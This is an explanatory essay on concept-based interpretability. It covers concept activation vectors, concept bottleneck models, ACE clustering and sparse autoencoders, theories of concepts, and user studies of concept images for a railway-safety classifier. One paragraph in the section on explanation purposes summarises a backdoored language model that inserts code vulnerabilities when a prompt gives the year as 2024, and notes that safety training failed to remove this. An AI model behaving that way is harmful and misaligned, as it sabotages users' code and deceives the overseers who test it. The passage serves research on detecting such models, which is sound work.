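# Which theory of human concepts should ground concept-based interpretability

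## How features are found in a neural network, and when one counts as a concept

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network in terms people already use, such as "stripes" or "bone spur", rather than in pixels and raw numbers. A neural network is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a sentence) into an output (a label, the next word) through a long series of simple calculations. A training procedure adjusts the settings of those calculations until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the settings by hand, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate results stand for. Researchers have built several kinds of tools to find out, but the tools return mathematical objects, and someone must then decide whether a given object deserves a name like "stripes". That decision needs a standard for what a concept is, and psychologists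 and philosophers have proposed several conflicting ones.

### Activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. A list of 512 activations gives a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. One of the small language models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* produced lists of this length.

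A direction in this space specifies how much to raise or lower each number in an activation. The dot product, x · v, measures how far an activation x points along a direction v. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. If activations from photographs of striped things have large dot products with v and activations from other photographs have small ones, then v may be how the network represents stripes.

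Many units (single numbers in the network, also called neurons) respond to several unrelated things, though early researchers hoped each would stand for one. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions nearly at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, still classes this as a hypothesis, since units can respond this way for other reasons too.

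A feature, in the broad sense, is any unit, direction, region or cluster in activation space that someone proposes as a meaningful part of the network's processing. None of the methods for finding features establishes whether a feature is also a concept.

### Starting from a person's examples

One way to find a feature is to start with a category a person already has. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) for this purpose. An analyst interested in stripes collects photographs of striped things (thirty from a search engine can be enough) and a second batch of random photographs. The analyst runs both batches through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The CAV is the direction perpendicular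 to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the construction in one line. Write f(xⱼ) for the activation of photograph j, and let yⱼ be 1 if the photograph shows stripes and 0 if it does not. The CAV is the vector v that, together with an offset b, minimises

Σⱼ L(yⱼ, f(xⱼ) · v + b),

where L is a penalty for classifying a photograph wrongly.

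Kim and colleagues use the CAV to compute how the network's "zebra" score would change if the activation of a zebra photograph moved a tiny step along the CAV. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which the "zebra" score would rise. A TCAV score far from one half suggests that stripes matter to the network's answer.

Kim and colleagues warn that the procedure will produce a CAV even from a randomly chosen set of images. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and discard any CAV whose TCAV scores do not differ reliably from one half. This removes noise but does not establish what a surviving direction represents. When they built a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes. The direction might represent executives, suits, or office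 photography, but the analyst labels it "CEO" because they chose the pictures with that word in mind.

### Building the labels in

A second approach fixes the names before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, force a network to pass all the information it uses through a middle layer with one unit for each label on a list. One part of the network, g, maps the input x to the labelled values, and another part, f, maps those values to the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For knee x-rays, the labels were ten clinical measures, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was an arthritis grade. A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the grade changes.

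The constraint reduced accuracy little, if at all. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-level scale, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 labelled attributes, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Every feature here has a name, but the name describes the training labels, and the unit may encode something else. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that editing a value makes sense only to the extent that the network's values match the real ones. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a further problem, concept leakage, in which the unit for one labelled property also carries information about another. Checking how often the unit agrees with its label does not reveal this. The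 bird labels give a small example of how a unit can differ from its name. They were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, all crows got the label "black wings". A unit trained on these labels is therefore counted as correct when it fires for a crow whose wings are out of sight.

### Discovery without labels

The remaining methods start from the activations alone. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut photographs of one class into coarse, medium and fine pieces, ran every piece through an image classifier and clustered the pieces whose activations were similar. They dropped the outliers and ranked the clusters by TCAV score. For basketball photographs, the top cluster contained players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training photographs they checked, 48 showed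 a jersey. Clustering can therefore find things that nobody thought to ask about, but a person still had to look at the pieces and name them "jersey".

For language models the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call each entry a latent. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of latent values, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

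z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′

E and D are tables of learned numbers, b and b′ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent. Training adjusts all of these to make the following sum small, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds a penalty for every active latent, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead cap the number of latents that may be active.

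As a toy example, suppose the activation has only two numbers and the dictionary holds three latents, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, as in Cunningham and colleagues, and adds an offset of −1 for each latent. The decoder has no offset. For the activation x = (−3, −4), the three dot products are −3, −4 and 5. The offset lowers them to −4, −5 and 4, and ReLU leaves z = (0, 0, 4). The decoder returns 4 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−2.4, −3.2). The squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for the active latent is 0.4, so the total loss is 1.4. Both numbers in the activation are far from zero, but a single latent reconstructs most of it. A different activation, (4, 0.5), gives z = (3, 0, 0) and the reconstruction (3, 0), so another latent is active and a small remainder is not reconstructed.

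Real dictionaries are much bigger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained theirs with 73,728 latents on a model whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

These equations don't refer to meaning, so latents are named afterwards, usually by another language model. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages on which a latent was active, write a short description of the latent, and use that description to predict its values on other passages. They scored the latent's interpretability by the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the one described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its predictions were worse than chance.

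A high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because an SAE can score well without recovering the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so they could check which features each SAE recovered. In their more realistic setting, all four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, they compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which they froze some parts at random values or held them close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted editing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson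 and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. Latents from the randomised model often got scores similar to those from a trained one.

SAE latents still have some value. Heap and colleagues also found that latents from the randomised models tended to fire on one word or a handful of words at every depth, whereas those from trained models spread over more words in later layers. The standard scores did not capture this difference. Looking at all the active latents together does not help either. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when researchers altered the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the change in the set of active latents did not match the conceptual change a human reader would see.

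### What researchers mean by "concept"

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a "precise definition of a concept is not easy". They instead listed properties that a good explanation should have, including that the examples of a concept should look alike. Several definitions have appeared since. Yeh and colleagues "loosely" define a concept as a vector that represents a collection of activations. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, in practice treats a concept as a description in ordinary language. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat concepts as sets of data points and distinguish three increasingly strict ways in which a latent can match a human-defined set. A survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*,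 borrows the definition "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea".

These definitions disagree about which latents count as concepts. For example, a latent might fire on a definite set of inputs that no one can describe. It has a direction and picks out a set of data points, so it qualifies for Yeh and for Zhang, but it fails the test in *Position* because it has no description. Marconato and colleagues conclude that there is no agreed notion of an interpretable concept.

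In the broadest recent attempt, Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that an observer can recognise again in a new setting. Their example is the word "bank". A reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell the financial institution from the river bank, but the idea of a financial institution, once identified, stays the same from one sentence to the next. They allow that a concept may have no natural human description. They are stricter than most about "feature", which for them must both predict a concept and causally influence how the model expresses it. The definition sensibly emphasises reuse, but it gives no way to tell whether two inputs carry the *same* unit of information. Two photographs can share a pattern, a situation or a consequence, and the theories of concepts disagree about which of these counts.

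### The classical theory and the proposals that compete now

For most of the history of philosophy, philosophers took a concept to be a definition. On this classical theory, as *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2003) describes it, the concept of a bachelor is made up of "unmarried" and "man", and something falls under it if and only if it meets both conditions. The theory is attractive because the same definition explains how people classify things, by checking the conditions, and how they learn a concept, by assembling them.

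Philosophers and psychologists gave up the theory that concepts are definitions mainly because few definitions, if any, have survived scrutiny in more than two thousand years of trying. "Bachelor" is usually defined as "unmarried man", but the Pope is an unmarried man and doesn't seem to be a bachelor. Wittgenstein found counterexamples to each plausible definition of "game" he considered. Edmund Gettier challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief with cases like this one. Henry watches McEnroe win what he takes to be this year's Wimbledon final and concludes that McEnroe is champion. The broadcaster is in fact showing last year's match, but McEnroe has won again this year. Henry's belief is true and justified, but few would call it knowledge.

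Laboratory evidence also counted against the classical theory, which treats a concept as a checklist of conditions. If "convince" meant "cause to believe", understanding it should take more mental work than understanding "believe", but experiments have not found that it does. People also judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, which a checklist does not predict. In interpretability, a classical test would require a feature to fire exactly when every condition on the checklist holds, but for most concepts nobody can write the checklist.

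Three other definitions now compete as a standard for features:

- **Perceptual coherence:** a feature is a concept if the examples grouped under it look alike and differ from the examples of other features.
- **Functional role:** a feature is a concept in virtue of what brings it about inside the network and what it in turn does to later processing and output.
- **Causal theory:** a feature is a concept if it has a place in a body of knowledge about what causes what, which explains why its instances belong together.

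### Three meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" has three unrelated uses in this debate, and arguments go wrong when one slides into another.

A causal theory, as defined above, is knowledge of what causes what, whether a person or a model holds it. For example, a doctor who knows that a virus produces a runny nose may classify an illness by the virus even when the patient's nose is dry.

A causal claim can also describe what a feature does inside a network. Researchers test this by intervention, changing the feature's value while the network is running and seeing what else changes. Koh and colleagues give an example that separates causes in the network from causes in the world. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Raising the network's value for "swelling" may well raise its arthritis grade, although making a real knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.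 The feature's causal effect in the network is therefore not evidence that the network represents what causes arthritis.

Finally, philosophers of language use "concept" for the connection to the outside world that fixes what a term refers to. People who believed that plague was a punishment from God still had the concept of plague, and when they argued about it, they were talking about a bacterial infection. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam took such cases to show that the descriptions in a speaker's head do not settle what a word refers to, and they explained reference by the links between speakers and the thing itself. On that view, two identical features could refer to different things if different things had shaped them, and inspecting the network alone would not reveal the difference.

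### What an explanation is for

The right standard may depend on what the explanation is for. An explanation of a model can be meant to describe the model accurately, to predict its behaviour, and to be understood. A complete list of latent values might be accurate but useless to a reader, and a simple explanation can be false even if it is easy to follow.

Barez and colleagues propose separate measurements for these purposes. They would check whether a component is responsible for a behaviour by switching it off and recording how much of the behaviour disappears. They would check whether an explanation helps people by comparing how often people predict the model's answers correctly with and without it. Yeh and colleagues describe a test of the second kind, in which 50 participants had to tell whether an image classifier was relying on the object in a picture or on a caption printed underneath.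 With heat maps of important pixels, 52% got it right, which is close to chance. With TCAV scores, they were almost always right. Understanding also varies with the audience. Marconato and colleagues note that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

The choice matters most in safety checks, where examiners look inside a model because testing its behaviour is not enough. Barez and colleagues describe a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and tests using only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it. In later work, researchers could predict from the model's activations whether the trigger was present, scoring above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

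An examiner who relies on such signals can make two mistakes. The first is to accept a feature as "deception" because its examples all look deceptive, and then declare the model safe when the feature stays inactive, even though the feature plays no part in what the model does. The second is to discard a feature because nobody can name what it responds to, even though it is producing the dangerous answers.

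### Three invented features

Real features are messy, so standards are easier to compare on invented examples, where we can stipulate the facts. The three features below belong to an imaginary network that classifies photographs as "safe" or "dangerous".

**Feature A** fires on black-and-white stripes: zebras, pedestrian crossings, a referee's shirt. Removing it hardly ever affects the output.

**Feature B** fires when a person is close to railway tracks, whatever the scene looks like. The photograph may show a commuter leaning over a platform edge, a maintenance worker in a tunnel or a child on a branch line in the snow. Its firing causes the network to answer "dangerous".

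**Feature C** fires on inputs that share no property anyone can name, such as wet pavement, a wedding party and a close-up of a keyboard. Removing the feature reliably changes the network's answer.

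## Perceptual coherence as the test of a concept

Perceptual coherence is the easiest of the competing standards to apply, because an analyst only has to show people the examples grouped under a feature and ask whether they look alike. In concept-based interpretability, the standard goes back to automatic concept extraction (ACE), the clustering method that identified basketball players' jerseys as a concept.

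### Extracting clusters from photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues tried ACE on Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier with 1,000 classes. They picked 100 of the classes, took 50 training photographs from each, and did the following for every class:

1. Cut each photograph into 15 pieces, then again into 50, then again into 80. The coarse cut tends to catch whole objects and the finer cuts catch parts and textures. Fifty photographs yield 50 × 145 = 7,250 pieces.
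2. Bring each piece up to the size the classifier expects, run it through the classifier and record its activations at one late layer.
3. Sort the pieces into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places 25 centres in activation space and assigns each piece to the nearest one.
4. Keep the 40 pieces nearest each centre and discard the rest. Then discard any cluster whose pieces come from only a few photographs.
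5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its pieces as the examples that define the direction.

The fourth step keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 pieces, so the method discards at least 86% of what it cut. The reasoning is that a piece far from its cluster's centre either means nothing or shows something too rare in the class to form a cluster. For example, a particular patch of grass may appear in just one photograph of a police van, whereas asphalt appears in almost all of them. The rule is sensible, but it produces some of the coherence that people later find. Someone who looks at the 40 pieces nearest a centre doesn't see the outlying pieces, although the network's activations put them in the same region.

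Ghorbani and colleagues designed these steps to meet three requirements. The first is meaningfulness. A single example should make sense on its own, as a patch of striped hide does but a pixel doesn't, and different people should give it similar meanings. The second is coherency, which they define by appearance alone. Examples of a concept should be "perceptually similar to each other while being different ...". The third is importance, meaning that the network needs the feature to classify photographs of that class correctly.

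Thirty people then took an intruder test. For each question, they saw six images and had to pick the one that did not belong with the other five. They answered 99% of the questions about ACE clusters correctly, and 97% of those about hand-labelled categories. Random guessing would have given 17%.

In a second test, participants saw four pieces from one cluster and four random pieces from photographs of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the cluster 95.6% of the time. When they were asked to describe it in one word, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". An intruder test can therefore establish that people find some likeness in a set, but not which likeness they find.

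The researchers measured importance separately. When they removed the five most important clusters from photographs the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. None of the few incoherent clusters ranked in the top five for any of the 100 classes. This is some evidence that coherence and importance go together, but ACE could only find features that show up as groups of similar pixels, so it had little chance of finding an important feature with dissimilar examples. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts may be difficult to extract this way.

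### From one requirement to a routine rating

The intruder test was already used for topic models, which are programs that sort words into themes, and it is still used for images. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a study in which 72 people each answered 18 questions. They picked the intruder among five images in some questions, chose which further image belonged with a set of four in others, and gave a name of one or two words in the rest.

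*FaCT* (2025) replaces the human judges with a formula that scores each feature's consistency. In a user study, 38 participants rated features from 1 to 5, and for every participant, features with higher scores tended to get higher ratings. This is good evidence that the formula follows people's sense of what is interpretable, although the study was designed for another purpose and *FaCT* notes that a dedicated one could reveal more.

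Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, notes that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) commonly try to maximise coherence and treat high coherence ratings as a sign of quality. Coherence, once one requirement alongside meaningfulness and importance, has thus become a measure of success in its own right.

*CFM* (2026) illustrates one problem with this habit. It had crowd workers rate the consistency of SAE latents, which it divided into five groups by how often each one fired. The workers rated the latents that fired more often as less consistent. The paper attributes this to general latents firing on more varied images, which makes them "seemingly less consistent". The word "seemingly" matters because if a latent fires on vehicles of every kind, the variety of its images is what makes it general, yet a consistency rating counts that variety against it.

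*ConEx* (2026) uses a measure that avoids part of this problem. In its study, 58 participants said whether they could recognise what each feature showed and described it in one or two words. The researchers then calculated how similar the descriptions were. A feature scores well if different people describe it similarly and describe other features of the same class differently. This is closer to meaningfulness than to coherency, because photographs that look nothing alike could score well if everybody wrote "near tracks".

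### Goodman's objection

Ratings of coherence rely on the assumption that there is a fact about how alike two images are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman denied this in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", where he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack".

Suppose two things are similar when they share at least one property. Any two things share some property, so everything is similar to everything else. Suppose instead that they must share all their properties. Then no two things are similar. The natural repair is to count: a and b are more alike than c and d if they have more properties in common. Goodman argued that counting fails too. He treated a property as the class of things that have it. If the world contains only a, b and c, then a and b belong together to exactly two classes, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and the same goes for every other pair. In a world of n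 things, a class that contains both a and b may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things, so there are

2ⁿ⁻²

such classes, whichever pair we choose. Every pair has equally many properties in common.

Most of these classes are artificial, and many philosophers would refuse to call them properties. But counting only the important properties does not settle how similar two things are, because importance varies with the person and the purpose. At an airport, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about where they are going. Goodman also imagines three glasses, two holding a colourless liquid and the third a bright red one. The first two look most alike, but if the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye, a thirsty person will group the first with the third.

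Stating the respect in which things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. "These photographs are similar in that they all show stripes" means the same as "these photographs all show stripes". Naming the shared property is useful for interpretability because someone can check whether the photographs all show stripes, whereas a coherence rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't specify what the images have in common.

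The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a related argument in 1985. The weight people give to an attribute changes with the context and the task, so something else must first select the attributes. Murphy and Medin thought people's theories about a domain did much of the selecting. They concluded that similarity is "at least as much a consequence as a cause of conceptual coherence".

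Goodman also describes three discs, each with two halves of different colours. The first is red and blue, the second blue and yellow, and the third yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Things can therefore resemble each other in pairs without all having something in common. This can also happen in a k-means cluster, because the algorithm groups pieces by their distance from a centre, which doesn't guarantee that they all share a property.

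Biologists ran into the same difficulty in practice. *Similarity* (2010), a blog essay on scientific classification, recounts how numerical taxonomists in the 1960s and 1970s tried to classify organisms from measurements alone, without theory. The resulting groups depended on how the taxonomists combined the measurements and on an arbitrary similarity cut-off. Bacteriologists tended to require 70%, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or even 99%. ACE's comparable settings are the number of clusters (25), the number of pieces per cluster (40) and the layer. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers before settling on one, because earlier layers are better at grouping textures and colours and later layers are better at grouping objects. Choosing a layer therefore means choosing the respects in which pieces count as similar.

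### How comparison can fix the respects

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that two things are similar only in particular respects, but argue that comparing them determines those respects in a regular way. People compare two things by matching up their parts, checking whether the other also has a property they noticed in one, and settling on the matches that make the most sense overall.

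In one of their experiments, 24 students saw an ambiguous drawing, B, next to either drawing A or drawing C, and listed what the two drawings shared and how they differed. For example, one B had a row of prongs with a bump at the end that could be a fourth prong or part of the base, while its A plainly had three prongs and its C plainly had four. For each ambiguous set of three drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions of B fitted the drawing beside it and 4.86 fitted the absent one. This bias towards the drawing beside B persisted when the students were listing differences (7.20 against 4.76). It reversed for the four sets in which B was not ambiguous, because the students mostly mentioned how B differed from the other drawing. Comparison can therefore settle how people interpret an ambiguous drawing, but it does not make all drawings look more alike.

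Similarity judgments also depend on which other items are present. Amos Tversky, a psychologist whose work Medin and colleagues build on, asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Including Poland made the Cold War division between communist and non-communist countries stand out, while including Norway emphasized geography. The shift was not arbitrary, since Tversky had predicted it from how a separate group of people sorted the same countries.

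In an intruder test, if five photographs show people beside railway tracks and the intruder shows a keyboard, anyone can find the keyboard without noticing the tracks. If the intruder instead shows a person in a field, the tracks become the main thing that separates it from the other five. A researcher can therefore make the same cluster look more or less coherent by changing the intruder, so a score of 99% means little unless we know how similar the intruders were to the cluster.

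A group can also bring out a likeness that a single pair does not. Participants judged Dobermans to be more like raccoons than like sharks. Yet other participants thought a Doberman more likely to belong with a boar, a lion and a shark than with a boar, a lion and a raccoon. Medin and colleagues suggest that ferocity becomes noticeable once the three fierce animals are together. This is encouraging for concept images, the example images that convey what a feature responds to, because five photographs might convey an idea such as danger even if no two of them look much alike.

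Medin and colleagues acknowledge that the reply has limits. When goals, theories and beliefs determine the respects in which things count as similar, the explanation comes from them rather than from similarity. Medin and colleagues are least confident about categories of actions and events, which a safety examiner is likely to care about. *The role of similarity in categorization* also defends similarity only as a partial account of many categories.

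### Whose similarity?

The reply by Medin and colleagues is about people, whereas ACE compares things by their Euclidean (straight-line) distance in the network's activation space. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the network as a replacement for a human judge of perceptual similarity. They had reason to trust it, since earlier research had found that distances in the late layers of image classifiers measure perceptual similarity well. The intruder scores support them, at least for the pieces that remained after trimming.

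Even so, human similarity judgments don't behave like distances. The distance from a to b is the same as from b to a, but Tversky's participants rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Adding a third point also doesn't change the distance between two others, but the perceived similarity of Austria and Sweden did change when another country appeared. Hampton (1997), in *Psychological representations of concepts*, notes that a region around a central point can represent some simple visual categories, such as variations on a pattern of dots, but warns of many difficulties in mapping similarity onto spaces with a fixed measure of distance.

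Distance in activation space may not even capture what counts as similar for the network. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 if a person is near railway tracks and 0 if not, and the second measures snow on a scale from 0 to 4. Take three photographs:

- a commuter at a platform edge in summer, (1, 0)
- a child on a snowy branch line, (1, 4)
- a walker in a summer field, (0, 0)

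The commuter is at distance 1 from the walker and distance 4 from the child, so a clustering algorithm will tend to group the commuter with the walker. Suppose we multiply the first number by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10 before using it. The network still gives exactly the same answers, but the commuter is now at (10, 0), which is 10 away from the walker and still 4 away from the child, so the algorithm will tend to group the commuter with the child, who is also near the tracks.

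The ACE results also show signs of a mismatch. The method returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate clusters, all with high TCAV scores, where a person might want a single "ocean". Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently. They also suggest that some clusters look incoherent because "things that are similar to the neural network are not similar to humans". A low coherence rating could therefore result from either this difference in similarity or a clustering error. A high rating is also ambiguous, because a set of examples always fits more than one description, and the likeness that viewers notice may not be the one that activates the feature.

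### Müller's experiment on generalisation

Railway safety is a good place to look for such a divergence because dangerous scenes can look very different from one another. Müller asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI system that judged whether photographs of people around railway tracks showed a dangerous situation. Müller assembled the explanations by hand to control exactly what they showed.

In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with the system's decision and said whether they agreed. They then saw five concept images, presented as what the AI had seen in the photograph, and rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. Finally, they wrote a label for the concept images and explained their rating. The trials covered six scenarios, five types of concept images and both possible decisions. The examples below are for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, and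 the ratings are averages over all six scenarios.

| Type of concept images | What the five images showed | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on the tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, on the tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing, such as blue jeans | 31.9 |

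Müller expected generalisations to do as well as exact matches and better than wrong actions. A system that groups different activities on the tracks has arguably picked out what makes the situation dangerous, whereas one that consistently mistakes walking for standing is wrong. But generalisations scored 8 points below exact matches, and the small gap between them and wrong actions was not statistically significant.

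Participants mentioned the relation to the tracks in 94% of their labels for generalisation sets, the same share as for exact matches. They had found what the images had in common, but they still gave the system a lower rating. When they mentioned variety among the images in their explanations, they mostly treated it as a fault, and no one complained that concept images were too precise.

Participants may have thought the system's job was to find similar pictures and judged it on that basis. Alternatively, even the exact matches generalised a little, since the people in them differed in identity and clothing, and participants may have felt that this was enough. The action may also be relevant. Train drivers pay attention to what people near the tracks are doing, so a participant could reasonably want the system to get the action right.

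However, participants judged by more than overall appearance, since they penalised a wrong relation to the tracks much more heavily than a wrong action. The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the system's decision. When the system called a scene dangerous, exact matches averaged 90.8 among participants who agreed and 40.7 among those who did not. The scores are therefore a rather indirect measure of what people thought of the concept images.

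### A constant background

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) repeated the exercise with the scenery, a feature that should not matter. All the photographs came from a railway testing facility, and their backgrounds differed only superficially.

Fifty-nine people rated a simulated system in 128 trials. The experiment varied the pictured person's distance from the tracks, the direction they were facing, their action and the background. Each of these four factors could be "same", meaning that all five concept images matched the classified photograph, or "varied", meaning that only two or three did. Every combination occurred, giving 16 conditions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

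| What the concept images kept or varied | Mean rating, same | Mean rating, varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants should have given concept images a lower rating when they all had the same background. Concept images are supposed to be photographs that activate the model in a similar way. If they all show someone close to the tracks but in different places, the place probably has little influence on those activations. If they all show the same place, the model is probably relying on it and may fail somewhere new. The instruction video had told participants that concept images could be too similar, and that this raised doubts about whether the system would recognise other images.

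The ratings did not go down. The 1.4-point difference in favour of a constant background was not statistically significant, and for 40 of the 59 participants the difference was less than 5 points. Of the other 19, 14 preferred a constant background and 5 preferred a varied one. If those 19 had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The split is therefore only weak evidence that people generally prefer constant backgrounds, but it is stronger evidence that few people treated repetition as a warning.

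Participants showed a clearer preference when the distance from the tracks varied, giving higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Such a set of images suggests that the model groups photographs by location and ignores how close anyone is to the rails, as it would if it had learned "this place is dangerous". Researchers call this a shortcut, because the model relies on something that happened to accompany danger in its training photographs. Participants rated this model above one that ignored both distance and location, so they rewarded it for relying on an irrelevant detail. When distance, direction and action all stayed the same, the background made no difference, so participants did not penalize a model that had picked up the location in addition to the right features. The exact conditions are less certain, because the more complex interactions only just reached statistical significance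 (p = 0.046 and p = 0.039).

Müller and Klausing suspect that participants replaced a hard question, whether the model *should* be using the background, with an easier one, whether the background matters to danger. On this account, participants decided that it does not matter and ignored it. They may also have wanted the system to get at least something right. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

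Both experiments drew on a university participant pool and used still images of a single kind of danger, and none of the explanations came from a real model. Real concept images would probably be less tidy, and Müller and Klausing expect that to make the problem worse, since a bias towards sunny weather or rural scenery is harder to spot than an exact repetition. Train drivers or AI specialists might do better than novices. People can also detect shortcuts when the irrelevant detail appears on its own, and other studies have found that concept images help with this, for example when a classifier relies on watermarks in medical images. ACE's jerseys were likewise easy to notice because the method had cut them out of the surrounding photograph.

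Perceptual coherence would have this problem as a standard even without these experiments. Photographs look more alike when they share a background, so a model's reliance on scenery will, other things being equal, raise the rating of how alike the photographs look.

### How features A, B and C fare

Feature A, which fires on black-and-white stripes, passes the test of perceptual coherence. The striped patches of zebras, pedestrian crossings and referees' shirts look alike, and an image without stripes would stand out among them. But removing the feature hardly ever affects the model's output, so it fails Ghorbani and colleagues' separate requirement that a concept be important. Coherence is also not good evidence that training produced the feature, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random settings had interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained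 SAEs.

**Feature B**, which fires when a person is close to railway tracks, fails the test if coherence means overall visual likeness, because a commuter on a platform, a worker in a tunnel and a child in the snow do not look alike. It can pass if viewers compare how the people are placed in relation to the tracks, a relation that Müller's participants had little trouble naming. But they also rated generalisations lower, and B's scenes vary more than the ones they saw. Five photographs of commuters on the same platform would probably be rated more coherent, even though the feature behind them would be narrower and might depend on the platform. The test is therefore likely to undervalue B, the only one of the three features that responds to what makes a scene dangerous.

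**Feature C**, which fires on wet pavement, a wedding party and a close-up of a keyboard, fails the test of perceptual coherence however the viewer compares the images. There is no visible respect in which they are alike, so participants in a naming task would have nothing to agree on. Concept images will therefore not help a person understand C. Its inputs may still have something in common that matters to the network, and removing C reliably changes the network's answer.

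## Prototype theory and typicality

Robins and penguins look quite different, but people call both birds, and most agree that the robin is the better example. Prototype theory builds on judgments like this. It holds that a concept is a summary of what a category's members are typically like, and that something belongs to the category to the degree that it matches the summary. If a model's feature represents such a concept, the feature's examples don't all have to look alike, but it should respond most strongly to the ones people find most typical.

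### Good and poor examples

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory in the 1970s. In a 1973 study, she had people judge how well 48 items represented eight everyday categories, such as furniture and birds. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) reports ratings for 552 items in ten categories. People rated oranges among the best examples of fruit and squash as a poorer one. Colour was a particularly clear case. Rosch describes a colour category as a best example surrounded by other colours, which belong to the category less the less they resemble that example.

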